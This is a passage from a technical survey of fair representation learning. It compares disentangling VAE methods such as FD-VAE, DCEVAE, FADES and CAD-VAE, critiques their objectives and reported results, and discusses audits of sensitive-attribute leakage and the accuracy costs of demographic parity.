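A further loss swaps the non-sensitive codes within a pair and trains the decoder to still reconstruct the original records. The sensitive part must then encode every difference between the two people. If they differ in many ways besides the sensitive attribute, the non-sensitive part will keep little more than the label and what they share, so the method needs well-matched pairs.

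On Adult, FarconVAE predicted income with 84.7% accuracy, slightly better than its competitors, and an audit recovered sex with 67.4% accuracy, close to what always guessing the larger group would achieve. On German, which has 1,000 records, its label accuracy was 83%, compared with 78% for Sarhan and colleagues' method. The audit's accuracy on German had a standard deviation of 13 to 18 points over ten runs, too large to rank the methods by leakage. Oh and colleagues also tested bird photographs in which water birds usually appear in front of water. FarconVAE, applied to the features of an existing robust model, raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 86% to 92%.

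FarconVAE's encoder takes the record, the label and the sensitive attribute as input. A new applicant's label is unknown, so a separate classifier has to predict it first. If that classifier is unfair, its predictions can bring information about the applicant's group back into the code. A lender would also have to ask applicants for the sensitive attribute, which isn't necessary with the Flexibly Fair VAE.

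### One label or many

Giving the target label its own latent part makes the encoder specific to that label. A bank with four labels to predict and three sensitive attributes can use one Flexibly Fair VAE for all of them. With FD-VAE, it would need 28 models if it trained one for each of the four labels and each of the seven combinations of attributes to ignore. The restriction matters little to an organisation that makes only one kind of decision.

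Using the code for a different label brings back the problem that FD-VAE was meant to solve. The decoder makes the encoder keep information about other labels, but this information can be in any of the three parts, including the one that the user discards. Sarhan and colleagues' model has no decoder, so its training does little to preserve such information. They list this dependence on a target task as a limitation and suggest adding reconstruction. *Fair Transfer Learning with Factor Variational Auto Encoder* (2023) returns to the original aim and assumes that the later labels are unknown during training.

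None of these experiments measured fairness after removing several sensitive attributes together. Park and colleagues handled sex and age in separate models. Sarhan and colleagues used one sensitive attribute per dataset, with as many as 100 values. Oh and colleagues also treated one attribute at a time, as did Zhao, Shao and colleagues. Only Ding and colleagues' model separated two attributes at once.

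FD-VAE would be awkward to extend to several sensitive attributes. With two, information can be shared by the label and either attribute, by both attributes, or by all three variables. Giving each variable and each overlap its own part requires 2^(k+1) − 1 parts for k attributes, which is 7 for two attributes and 15 for three. At 20 coordinates per part, the code would grow from 60 coordinates for one attribute to 140 for two and 300 for three.

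The method of Shkabrii and colleagues accepts attributes with more than two values, so a user could treat each combination of sex and age as a separate value. They prove an upper limit on the parity gap for such attributes, but the limit includes a factor that can be as large as √2 divided by the share of the smallest group. This maximum is 2.8 for two equal groups and 141 if the smallest subgroup is 1% of the population, so the limit guarantees very little when subgroups are small.

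## Adding a latent part for information that label and attribute share

Some information predicts both the target label y and the sensitive attribute a. FD-VAE sends this information to a shared latent part z_R only indirectly, through losses that push it out of the other two parts. Other models try to control more precisely where it goes. DCEVAE relies on a causal graph specified in advance, while FADES and CAD-VAE use conditional mutual information and need no graph.

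### Using a causal graph

*Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2020) introduced DCEVAE to achieve counterfactual fairness. This criterion requires that a person's prediction would have had the same distribution if their sensitive attribute had been different. Checking it means deciding which other features would also have changed. The paper gives the example of a woman who went to a women-only school. If she had been a man, she would have gone to a different school but would still have been born in the same year.

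DCEVAE takes these decisions from the graph, which sorts the features into those that a influences (the descendants x_d) and the rest (x_r). Each group has its own latent variable, u_d for x_d and u_r for x_r. The decoder computes x_d from a and u_d, x_r from u_r alone, and y from a, u_d and u_r.

The variable u_d has to be independent of a, because the decoder already adds the attribute's effect on x_d. But u_r may remain correlated with a. Training therefore penalises

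KL( q(a, u_r, u_d) ‖ q(a, u_r) q(u_d) )

with FactorVAE's discriminator. The shuffle separates u_d from the other two variables but keeps each person's a and u_r together.

Two earlier causal models, CEVAE and mCEVAE, each had a single latent variable. In CEVAE, this variable also captures the effects of the attribute a, so they persist when a changes. mCEVAE, a modified version, removes these effects with an MMD penalty, but the penalty also removes information that is correlated with a and not caused by it.

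DCEVAE computes a counterfactual in three steps:

1. The encoder infers u_d and u_r from the person's record, including a and y.
2. The program replaces a with its other value.
3. The decoder computes new values for x_d and y. The features in x_r stay as they were.

For fair predictions, a further penalty reduces the difference between the decoder's predictions of y for the two values of a.

On Adult, with gender as the attribute, Kim and colleagues put race, age and native country in x_r and everything else in x_d. Before adding the fairness penalty, they estimated how much switching gender changes the probability of a high income. The value in the real data was 19.4 percentage points. DCEVAE estimated 18.3, mCEVAE 14.8 and CEVAE 9.5.

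Counterfactual fairness doesn't guarantee demographic parity, because u_r can carry information about a. If the women in a dataset are younger than the men, a counterfactually fair model can still use age to predict income, and its predictions will then differ between the sexes.

The main drawback is the graph. Jang and Wang point out in *FADES* that it requires domain knowledge and that its validity is hard to check. Links between the two groups of features are also a problem. For example, age affects whether someone has a moustache, but DCEVAE's decoder computes the moustache feature from a and u_d only. The effect of age therefore has to go into u_d, which makes u_d dependent on u_r. CF-VAE, a later model introduced in *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022), learns its representation without the target label but also takes its graph from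 domain knowledge.

### The four parts of FADES

FADES has a target part z_Y, a sensitive part b, a shared part z_R and a residual part z_X for everything else, such as the background of a photograph. For images, the first three have 32 coordinates each and z_X has 416. One classifier predicts y from z_Y and z_R, and another predicts a from b and z_R.

The aim is that the two predictions should be independent once z_R is known, so that z_R accounts for everything they have in common. Besides the usual VAE terms and the two classification losses, training uses three terms:

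- a penalty on the conditional mutual information between label and attribute given z_R
- a penalty on the total correlation between z_Y, z_R and b
- a reward, with weight β, for H(ŷ | z_R) + H(â | z_R), where â is the predicted attribute. This is the uncertainty that remains if one knows only z_R.

The reward is necessary because z_R could otherwise determine both y and a. The conditional mutual information would then be zero, since no uncertainty about y or a would remain given z_R.

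For the first penalty, Jang and Wang use the true attribute in place of its prediction, which they found more stable:

I(ŷ; a | z_R) = H(ŷ | z_R) − H(ŷ | a, z_R)

They average this with the corresponding expression for â and y. To estimate the first entropy for one person, the program combines that person's z_R with the z_Y of everyone in the batch and averages the resulting predictions. For the second, it averages only over people with the same value of a as that person.

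Suppose half the batch are men and half are women. With one person's z_R held fixed, the average predicted probability of y = 1 is 0.9 with the men's target codes and 0.3 with the women's. The overall average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropies for 0.9 and 0.3 are 0.47 and 0.88 bits, which average 0.68. The estimate is the difference, about 0.3 bits, and the encoder can reduce it by making the men's and women's target codes more alike.

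This procedure ignores any link between z_Y and z_R, so it can miss some dependence. Let a and z_R be independent fair coins and let z_Y be their exclusive-or. A prediction that copies z_Y then shares 1 bit with a once z_R is known. But z_Y has the same distribution in both groups, so the estimate is zero. The total correlation penalty covers this case, provided that b captures a. The penalty uses a discriminator, so FADES still involves some adversarial training, although the paper presents the method as avoiding it.

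### What independence costs the target part

If the parts are independent, and b and z_R together determine a, then z_Y is independent of a, for the same reason as when a user removes coordinates from a Flexibly Fair VAE. A classifier that uses only z_Y then satisfies demographic parity.

However, such a classifier cannot perfectly predict a label that is correlated with the attribute a. Jang and Wang state that the shared part makes it possible to recover both y and a while keeping z_Y and b independent. This is true of classifiers that also receive z_R, but the paper's fairness tests use z_Y alone. The conflict between accuracy and independence therefore remains, because the final classifier cannot use the information in z_R.

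The loss can be total. Let a be a fair coin, let n be 1 for a random 20% of people, and let

y = a exclusive-or n

so that y and a agree for 80% of people. Now set z_R = a and z_Y = n, and leave b empty. The parts are independent, z_R determines a, and z_R and z_Y together determine y. Once z_R is known, a has no uncertainty left, so the conditional mutual information is zero. But half of the people with n = 0 have y = 1, and so do half of those with n = 1. On its own, z_Y predicts y no better than a coin flip.

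A different target part would work much better. Let u be a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of a, and let y be 1 if u is below 0.2, 0 if u is above 0.8, and equal to a in between. Label and attribute again agree for 80% of people, but z_Y = u predicts y with 70% accuracy. No code that is independent of a can do better, because y = 1 for 80% of one group and 20% of the other, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 60 percentage points.

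The next table compares these solutions with two others. In the last row, a is c XOR e₁ and y is c XOR e₂, where c is a hidden fair coin, and e₁ and e₂ are independent and each equal 1 for 11.3% of people. All four solutions have independent parts and zero conditional mutual information.

| Shared part z_R | Target part z_Y | Sensitive part b | FADES's reward before weighting | Accuracy from z_Y alone |
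|---|---|---|---|---|
| y and a | empty | empty | 0 bits | 50% |
| a | n | empty | 0.72 bits | 50% |
| a | u | empty | 0.72 bits | 70% |
| c | e₂ | e₁ | 1.02 bits | 50% |

The reward discourages the first solution, as intended. It is the same for the second and third, because it depends only on the information in z_R, which is identical in both. It is highest for the fourth, where z_R is the common cause of y and a, as intended in FADES, but z_Y alone is useless.

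H(ŷ | z_R) measures how much information z_Y adds about ŷ when z_R is already known. If the latent parts are independent, this is an upper limit on the information z_Y provides about ŷ by itself, so raising the limit does not necessarily raise the information z_Y provides.

Real labels are seldom exclusive-ors, in which neither input is useful without the other. If lipstick and an open mouth each make a face more likely to be labelled "smiling", each helps predict the label on its own. In the experiments, z_Y alone predicted smiling with 92% accuracy. On UTKFace, Jang and Wang varied β from 0 to about 1 and found the best results around 0.5. They suspect that larger values force shared information back into z_Y and b.

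### Results for FADES

The following table shows accuracy, equalised-odds gap and Δ_DP, in percentages or percentage points. The equalised-odds gap is usually the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. The sensitive attribute is fur colour for the dog and cat pictures, and gender elsewhere. ODVAE is Sarhan and colleagues' model with orthogonal priors, and FairFactorVAE is a 2023 model that removes sensitive information from the whole code.

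| Model | CelebA (smiling) | UTKFace (over 35) | Dogs and cats | Adult (income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADES | 91.8 / 3.2 / 12.5 | 80.2 / 5.7 / 10.2 | 76.9 / 5.5 / 8.6 | 84.5 / 9.6 / 16.2 |
| Guided VAE | 91.9 / 4.9 / 13.3 | 81.9 / 20.7 / 19.7 | 74.5 / 6.5 / 13.1 | 85.1 / 11.2 / 18.2 |
| Flexibly Fair VAE | 89.1 / 7.5 / 7.1 | 76.7 / 27.1 / 20.6 | 72.7 / 6.7 / 11.1 | 80.2 / 6.3 / 9.2 |
| ODVAE | 88.5 / 3.8 / 10.1 | 73.7 / 16.7 / 21.2 | 68.5 / 5.3 / 3.1 | 79.2 / 25.7 / 16.3 |
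| FairDisCo | 83.9 / 7.4 / 5.1 | 76.6 / 26.6 / 20.0 | 68.0 / 11.5 / 11.9 | 80.1 / 12.9 / 13.6 |
| FairFactorVAE | 91.4 / 5.5 / 13.6 | 72.0 / 9.6 / 13.7 | 70.7 / 5.5 / 11.0 | 78.3 / 9.6 / 12.8 |

FADES did best on UTKFace, where its equalised-odds gap was less than a third of the Guided VAE's at nearly the same accuracy. On Adult, the Flexibly Fair VAE had smaller gaps than FADES on both measures but was 4.3 points less accurate. On CelebA, the Flexibly Fair VAE and FairDisCo both had a much smaller Δ_DP than FADES. Jang and Wang tuned every method for the smallest equalised-odds gap, so the demographic parity results might differ with other settings.

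The CelebA figures also show that z_Y was not independent of gender. Δ_DP differs from the gap in base rates times |TPR − FPR| by at most the equalised-odds gap. About half of the faces in CelebA are labelled as smiling, so an accuracy of 91.8% means that TPR − FPR is about 0.84. Since Δ_DP was 12.5 points and the equalised-odds gap was 3.2, the smiling rates of men and women must differ by at least (12.5 − 3.2) / 0.84, or 11 points. The predictions reproduced most of this difference, so FADES came closer to equalised odds than to the independence it was designed for.

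Equalised-odds gaps were larger for labels more strongly linked to gender. The supplement to *FADES* (2024) reports gaps of 11.9 points for blond hair and 29.2 for attractiveness, compared with 29.7 and 33.5 for the Flexibly Fair VAE.

A separate test used coloured handwritten digits. In training, 70% of the images of each digit had that digit's usual colour, while in the test every digit appeared equally often in every colour. The models reconstructed the test images, and two classifiers checked whether the digit and colour were preserved. FADES preserved the digit in 93.5% of cases and the colour in 95.3%, compared with 77.4% and 91.2% for the Flexibly Fair VAE. With a 95% colour bias and heavy image corruption, FADES fell to 74.4% and 86.8% but remained ahead on digits.

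### How CAD-VAE changes the objective

*CAD-VAE*, which appeared at a conference in 2026, keeps the four parts and the two classifiers that use z_R. It argues that FADES's estimate of conditional mutual information is unstable because it is computed from groups within a batch. CAD-VAE's derivation starts from I(ŷ; â | z_R) and simplifies it in three steps.

1. It replaces the predicted attribute â with the sensitive part b. The paper treats the two expressions as equal, but because the program computes â from b and z_R, the new one can be larger. This does no harm, since reducing the larger quantity also limits the smaller one.
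2. It writes the result as H(ŷ | z_R) − H(ŷ | b, z_R) and treats the first entropy as a constant. That holds only while z_R is fixed, and the encoder changes z_R throughout training.
3. It would now have to increase H(ŷ | b, z_R), but increases H(ŷ | b) instead.

The third step is the weak one. Knowing z_R as well as b can only reduce uncertainty, so

−H(ŷ | b, z_R) ≥ −H(ŷ | b)

The method is meant to make the left side small by minimising the right side, but the right side is a lower bound, so minimising it does not guarantee that the left side is small. For example, suppose b and z_R are independent fair coins and ŷ is their exclusive-or. Then H(ŷ | b) is 1 bit, the best possible value for the loss, but the conditional mutual information is also 1 bit, the worst possible value. This would require z_Y to contain a copy of b, which CAD-VAE's additional penalty on total correlation would detect.

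The simplified loss no longer depends on z_R, but it is still useful because it directly reduces what z_Y reveals about a, which demographic parity requires. Two opponent classifiers try to predict y from b and a from z_Y, and the encoder learns to make their predictions as uncertain as possible. This is close to the entropy maximisation of Sarhan and colleagues.

CAD-VAE also replaces FADES's reward with what it calls relevance learning, which rewards

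I(ŷ; y | z_R) + I(â; a | z_R)

The first of these is H(ŷ | z_R) − H(ŷ | y, z_R), and the second has the same form. FADES's reward contains only the first entropy in each difference. If the classifiers are perfect, the subtracted entropies are zero and the two rewards are equal.

In practice they differ, because CAD-VAE estimates H(ŷ | y, z_R) by averaging predictions over the target codes of people with the same label. For the four solutions in the earlier table, the estimated reward is 0, 0, 0.53 and 0 bits. In the exclusive-or solution, n has the same distribution among people with y = 1 as among everyone else, so averaging within the label changes nothing and the difference is zero. In the third solution, u tends to be lower among people with y = 1, which makes the difference positive. The approximation therefore favours the one solution in which z_Y is useful by itself, while the exact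 formula would not.

In the *CAD-VAE* preprint, raising the weight of the opponent loss to 5 and that of the relevance loss to 60 improved both accuracy and fairness on CelebA. Raising them further continued to reduce the equalised-odds gap but lowered accuracy.

### Results for CAD-VAE

The conference version gives the following figures, in the same order as before. The last column covers coloured digits with a 70% colour bias, where the label is the digit and the sensitive attribute is the colour.

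| Model | CelebA (smiling) | UTKFace (over 35) | Dogs and cats | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-VAE | 93.9 / 2.1 / 6.5 | 82.8 / 4.5 / 13.7 | 78.1 / 4.8 / 6.9 | 98.4 / 7.6 / 10.8 |
| FADES | 91.8 / 3.4 / 13.5 | 81.2 / 5.9 / 13.9 | 76.9 / 5.8 / 8.6 | 97.3 / 9.4 / 16.0 |
| Guided VAE | 91.9 / 4.7 / 13.1 | 81.9 / 20.4 / 19.7 | 74.8 / 6.4 / 13.1 | 96.1 / 10.9 / 17.6 |
| Flexibly Fair VAE | 89.2 / 7.6 / 7.2 | 76.6 / 26.9 / 20.1 | 72.9 / 5.9 / 11.0 | 95.2 / 8.1 / 9.2 |
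| ODVAE | 88.6 / 3.9 / 10.3 | 73.6 / 16.5 / 21.0 | 68.9 / 5.1 / 3.8 | 95.7 / 24.7 / 16.2 |
| FairDisCo | 83.9 / 7.4 / 5.1 | 76.6 / 26.6 / 20.0 | 68.0 / 11.5 / 11.1 | 94.9 / 12.9 / 13.6 |
| FairFactorVAE | 91.4 / 5.5 / 13.6 | 72.0 / 9.6 / 13.4 | 70.7 / 5.5 / 11.0 | 95.7 / 9.6 / 12.8 |

CAD-VAE has the highest accuracy and the smallest equalised-odds gap on all four datasets. However, its demographic-parity gap is larger than FairDisCo's on CelebA, ODVAE's on the dogs and cats, and the Flexibly Fair VAE's on the digits.

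Some of these figures should be read with caution. Five of the competing methods' gaps on the coloured digits match, to three decimal places, the gaps that FADES reports for the same methods on Adult. They are the Flexibly Fair VAE's Δ_DP (0.092) and both gaps for FairDisCo (0.129 and 0.136) and FairFactorVAE (0.096 and 0.128). Six of the other seven gaps differ by at most one percentage point. The two datasets are unrelated, and the methods' accuracies on them differ. The figures are the same in the preprint and the conference version. The preprint defines both gaps only for a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, whereas this task has ten digits and ten colours.

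CAD-VAE's results changed between the two versions. On CelebA, accuracy is 92.3% and Δ_DP is 11.2 in the preprint, compared with 93.9% and 6.5 in the conference version. The equalised-odds gap stayed at 2.1, and the competing methods' figures did not change.

The newer Δ_DP is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. By the same calculation as before, the FADES row implies that smiling rates differ by at least 12 points between men and women. A classifier with 93.9% accuracy has a TPR − FPR of about 0.88, so with an equalised-odds gap of 2.1 its Δ_DP should be at least 12 × 0.88 − 2.1, or about 8 points. Assuming that both models used the same test images, the newer figure is too low, while the preprint's 11.2 is consistent with this bound. A Δ_DP of 11.2 would put CAD-VAE behind the Flexibly Fair VAE, ODVAE and FairDisCo on demographic parity for CelebA.

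With a 95% colour bias, CAD-VAE classified 86.7% of the digits correctly, against 78.2% for FADES and 74.4% for the Flexibly Fair VAE, and it had the smallest gaps. In the preprint's results for attractiveness, CAD-VAE had an equalised-odds gap of 26.8 points and a Δ_DP of 29.0. Both are smaller than FADES's 30.8 and 34.6 in the same table, but still large.

### Removing one term at a time

Both papers also tested their methods on top of CLIP, an existing image model, on the fairness benchmark Facet. They retrained the added layer without some of its terms. This table shows the worst-group and average accuracy in per cent.

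| Version | FADES: worst group / average | CAD-VAE: worst group / average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear classifier on CLIP | 0.0 / 65.7 | 1.2 / 65.5 |
| Full method | 69.8 / 69.2 | 70.0 / 70.5 |
| Without the conditional mutual information term | 65.9 / 67.6 | 20.4 / 67.7 |
| Without the reward that limits z_R | 30.5 / 34.2 | 24.0 / 64.2 |
| VAE objective only | 16.3 / 17.3 | 16.3 / 67.3 |

For FADES, the conditional mutual information penalty made little difference, but removing the reward halved the average accuracy. This fits the calculation above, in which z_Y holds no information if z_R holds all of it. For CAD-VAE, both terms mattered for the worst group but hardly affected the average.

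The two ablations disagree too much to support firm conclusions about each term's effect. With the VAE objective alone, both papers report a worst-group accuracy of 16.34%, but their average accuracies are 17.27% and 67.27%. For the full version of FADES, the worst-group accuracy is higher than the average, which is impossible if the groups cover everyone.

### Counterfactual images made by swapping parts

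A model that divides its latent code into separate parts can produce counterfactual images without a causal graph. It encodes a source image and a reference image, replaces one part of the source's code with the same part of the reference's code, and decodes the result.

Jang and Wang did this on CelebA with smiling as the label and gender as the attribute. Swapping b changed the person's apparent gender. Swapping b and z_R together also added make-up to faces that became female and moustaches to faces that became male. Swapping z_X changed features such as the background. *CAD-VAE* shows similar swaps, and also gradual blends in which make-up appears step by step while the smile stays the same.

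Without a causal graph, the user must decide which swap is the right counterfactual. If lipstick is a consequence of gender, a fair comparison should change both; otherwise, it should change only b. The shared part z_R captures what tends to occur together in the data, which isn't enough to determine which swap is right. Swapping z_R can also change evidence about the label, because z_R helps predict y.

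Whether a woman with a moustache counts as a success depends on which attribute is changed. Kim and colleagues changed the Mustache attribute and counted it as a success if a woman remained a woman. According to a classifier, their model, DCEVAE, preserved the Male label in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 84.7 to 89.0% for the other VAEs, but produced the intended value of Mustache only about half of the time. Jang and Wang instead changed the gender of a man with a moustache, and counted a woman with a moustache as a failure. The Flexibly Fair VAE and FairDisCo both failed in this way. FADES produced a more natural female face even though only b had changed, so b apparently held some information about the moustache that was meant for z_R.

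These swaps are a weak test of a classifier that uses only z_Y, because replacing b or z_R leaves z_Y unchanged and so cannot change the prediction. A stronger test would decode the mixed code into an image and encode that image again, since the new z_Y might differ from the old one.

The numerical scores measure how realistic the pictures are. The main one is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The preprint of *CAD-VAE* reports an FID after random swaps of 1.07 for its own model, slightly lower than the 1.17 it reports for FADES. It gives 3.710 for the Guided VAE and 1.409 for the Flexibly Fair VAE. The supplement to *FADES* has almost the same two numbers the other way round, with 1.407 for the Guided VAE and 3.712 for the Flexibly Fair VAE, so the scores cannot rank these two models. *FADES* also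 shuffled only the sensitive part, while *CAD-VAE* shuffled the target part as well.

### The number of overlaps with several attributes

FADES and CAD-VAE handle one sensitive attribute per task, so there is only one overlap. With k attributes and a label, any group of two or more of these k + 1 variables can share information. The number of such groups is

2^(k+1) − k − 2

which is 4 for two attributes, 11 for three and 2,036 for ten.

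A model with a part for each overlap could in principle offer the same choice as the Flexibly Fair VAE. To ignore sex but keep age, a user would delete the part for sex and every overlap that involves sex. With two attributes, the user would delete four of the seven parts and keep those for the label, for age, and for what only those two share. But the latent code would grow as quickly as an extended FD-VAE's. At 32 coordinates per part, four attributes would need 992 coordinates, while both papers use only 512 for images.

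FADES's estimates would also be worse if it had to average predictions within combinations of attributes, because a batch would contain too few people from small subgroups. The shuffling method of Funke and colleagues has the same problem.

Merging the attributes into a single attribute, with one value for each combination, would leave only one overlap, and FADES's penalty allows this. However, the subgroups would be no larger, and users could no longer choose which attributes to remove, because b and z_R would mix information about all of them.

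## Sensitive information that remains after removal, and accuracy that is lost

The independence penalties in these models rely on estimates, so a penalty can be small while the code still carries sensitive information. Users therefore need to audit the finished encoder on data from people who were not in its training set.

### Three audits

A factorised code needs three audits for each sensitive attribute a_j:

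1. Predict a_j from b_j alone. The prediction should be as good as one from the whole code.
2. Predict a_j from the rest of the code, or the combination of attributes if the user plans to delete several. This should work no better than guessing.
3. Predict y from the rest of the code, and measure the accuracy and the gaps between groups.

A code can pass one audit and fail another. A code of pure noise passes the second audit and produces no gaps in the third, but it is useless for predicting y. A code that leaks sensitive information can also produce small gaps in the third audit if that information does not help to predict the label used there.

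The second audit also shows how unfair a classifier could be. If an auditor answers "woman" for 65% of women and 35% of men, a lender could use the same answers to grant loans. Δ_DP would then be 30 points, so the largest possible gap is at least that, and a better auditor might find a larger one. Recovering the attribute proves that the code leaks it, but a weak auditor's failure to do so is little evidence that the code is safe.

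Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, warned that users may recover the sensitive attribute if their models are more powerful than the ones that hid it. The discriminator used in training is an especially poor auditor, because the encoder was trained to fool it. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, found cases where the auditor used in training measured a gap close to zero, but a new classifier on the same codes measured a gap of 80 points on a synthetic dataset and 40 to 50 points on images of 2D shapes.

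### What accuracy hides

Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, audited codes from several methods on Adult, COMPAS and Health. Even when the fairness penalties were strong, classifiers recovered the sensitive attribute with 100% accuracy from the codes of LAFTR, which trains against an adversary, and FCRL, which limits an estimate of mutual information.

FCRL nevertheless did very well on the third audit. When Deka and Sutherland used its Health codes to predict five medical conditions, Δ_DP between age groups was 0.8 to 2.3 points. The penalty strengths may have differed between the two tests, but small gaps on a few labels do not show that a code is safe to share.

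On the codes from their own MMD-based method, classifiers predicted the group no better than always guessing the larger one. Codes can pass this test and still lead to unequal decisions. Suppose 76% of people belong to the larger group, as in the Health test data, and one coordinate is on average half a standard deviation higher in the smaller group. The best possible classifier then identifies the group with 76.1% accuracy, hardly better than always guessing the larger group. But if a lender approved everyone above the midpoint between the two averages, the smaller group's approval rate would be 20 percentage points higher.

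The AUC is more informative here. It is the probability that the auditor ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. It would be 64% in this example, compared with 50% for a code that reveals nothing. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) recommends the AUC for this kind of audit, after finding that fair codes hid the attribute only slightly better than other codes by this measure. In the Adult audits of Sarhan and colleagues and of Oh and colleagues, accuracy was within about one percentage point of guessing, so these results do not rule out a substantial gap.

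Another option is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of codes could come from the same distribution, without classifying anyone. In the example, comparing 64 people from each group would detect the difference about 80% of the time. Deka and Sutherland ran such tests on their own codes and found that the tests were far more sensitive to leakage than classification accuracy was.

### A large audit of eight methods

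Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test so far, in *10 Years of Fair Representations*. They examined eight methods on six datasets, each with one binary sensitive attribute. For every combination of method and dataset, they split the data at random 15 times, searched for good settings, and trained the model with 11 penalty strengths. An automated machine-learning program then tried many kinds of classifier to recover the attribute from the codes. The experiments took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 fits by this program, which ran roughly 14 fits for each trained encoder.

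| Method | How it hides the attribute | Codes | Audit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | Gives the attribute to the decoder, adds an MMD penalty | Random | Near chance at strong penalties |
| ICVAE | VAE with a limit on mutual information | Random | Near chance at strong penalties |
| BinaryMI | Penalises the mutual information of binary codes | Random, binary | Near chance at strong penalties |
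| DetBinaryMI | Same penalty, no randomness | Rounded | Near chance at strong penalties |
| DebiasClassifier | Trains against an adversary | Deterministic, unrounded | Leaked |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Adds an MMD penalty | Deterministic, unrounded | Leaked |
| NVP | Moves the attribute into one coordinate and sets it to zero | Deterministic, unrounded | Leaked |
| Learning Fair Representations | Assigns people to clusters | Deterministic, unrounded in the software used | Leaked |

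For the four methods that leaked, the auditor stayed well above chance at many or all penalty strengths. The type of penalty does not explain the pattern, since the Variational Fair Autoencoder and Deep Domain Confusion both use the MMD. The main difference is that the other four methods add randomness to their codes or round them.

At high penalties, the DebiasClassifier made fairly even-handed predictions on COMPAS, but its codes still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that weak classifiers can produce this result, as with FD-VAE's small gap on UTKFace.

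The researchers chose each model's settings with the fairness penalty switched off and kept them at every penalty strength, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. For example, an adversary tuned for fairness might have removed more of the sensitive information.

### Why deterministic codes leak

Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If an encoder gives every record a different code, one can in principle work back from the code to the record, so the code contains just as much information about the attribute:

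I(z; a) = I(x; a)

They prove this for networks in which every layer is deterministic and one-to-one.

For example, an encoder could output a person's income in whole thousands of dollars plus their age divided by 1,000. The code 52.034 would mean an income of $52,000 and an age of 34. A small discriminator would probably miss the age, because ages 34 and 70 differ by only 0.036 in the code, but anyone who knows the format can read it off. Rounding the code to a whole number removes the age completely, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 removes nearly all of it.

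The theorem may not apply to a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, because such a layer need not be one-to-one. It could, for instance, give the age column a weight of exactly zero. Even when information remains in the code, it may be too hard for any practical classifier to extract. But using layers that are not one-to-one does not guarantee removal. Cerrato and colleagues built the DebiasClassifier with ReLU layers, which are not one-to-one because they turn every negative number into zero, and its codes still leaked sensitive information.

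Gitiaux and Rangwala proved that for any one-to-one deterministic encoder, there is some population in which the codes completely reveal the sensitive attribute but no auditor with a finite sample can detect this. In this worst case, the pattern found in one set of people gives no information about the next set.

Their remedy is to add normally distributed noise to each code. If the codes have a maximum length of t and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the expected difference between the largest possible gap and the one that a suitable auditor measures is at most

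2 exp(t² / 2σ²) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people sampled from the two groups. With t = 1 and 10,000 people in each group, the limit is about 7 points for σ = 1 and 30 points for σ = 0.5. For σ = 0.25 it exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing, so the noise has to be about as large as the codes.

Variational autoencoders add noise to z anyway, but a user who works with the encoder's means loses this protection.

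The large audit covers few factorised models. The Variational Fair Autoencoder has two parts, but it takes the attribute as an input rather than inferring it. NVP is the closest to the Flexibly Fair VAE because it collects the sensitive information in one coordinate and deletes it. It still leaked sensitive information on all six datasets. The audit did not include the Flexibly Fair VAE, FD-VAE, FADES or CAD-VAE, and it did not remove several attributes together.

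### How much accuracy parity costs

If an encoder removes the attribute, predictions of a correlated label may become less accurate. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) shows that, under parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

Suppose 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 would repay a loan. If a classifier predicts repayment at the same rate for both groups, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 60 percentage points. If the groups are the same size, accuracy can't exceed 70%.

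The bound does not determine how errors are divided between the groups. A bank that approves the best 50% of each group is wrong about 30% of each. If it approves 80% of each group, it can avoid errors in group 0 but is wrong about 60% of group 1. If group 1 is a tenth of the population, this second policy is still 94% accurate overall, so a high average accuracy can hide very poor predictions for a minority.

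Zhao and Gordon also extended the bound to approximate parity:

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates − Δ_DP

In the example, allowing a gap of 20 points raises the highest possible accuracy from 70% to 80%.

They tested this on Adult, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a high income. They trained a network against an adversary, giving the adversary increasing weight. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

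| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Δ_DP | Lowest sum the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

Reducing the gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points lowered accuracy by less than one point. Reducing it by the final 0.4 points lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points, which suggests that the strongest adversary mostly destroyed useful information.

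The bound explains little of these losses. Even without an adversary, the errors added up to 27.5 points, more than the 19.7 that the bound requires for exact parity. Income is hard to predict from these records, and the errors a classifier makes anyway count towards the total. The bound matters most when a label is easy to predict and the base rates are far apart.

Zhao and Gordon also proved that a code with the same distribution in both groups brings the groups' error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is similar for both groups. On Adult, the difference in error rates fell only from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 with the strongest one.

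*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) compared several methods that change how a classifier learns. Adversarial removal of the sensitive attribute had the lowest accuracy on every dataset.

### When removal can improve predictions

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removal cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. They call removal effective if it takes out information about the sensitive attribute *a* that an ordinary model would have stored, and harmless if the code keeps all the information the record contains about the target *y*.

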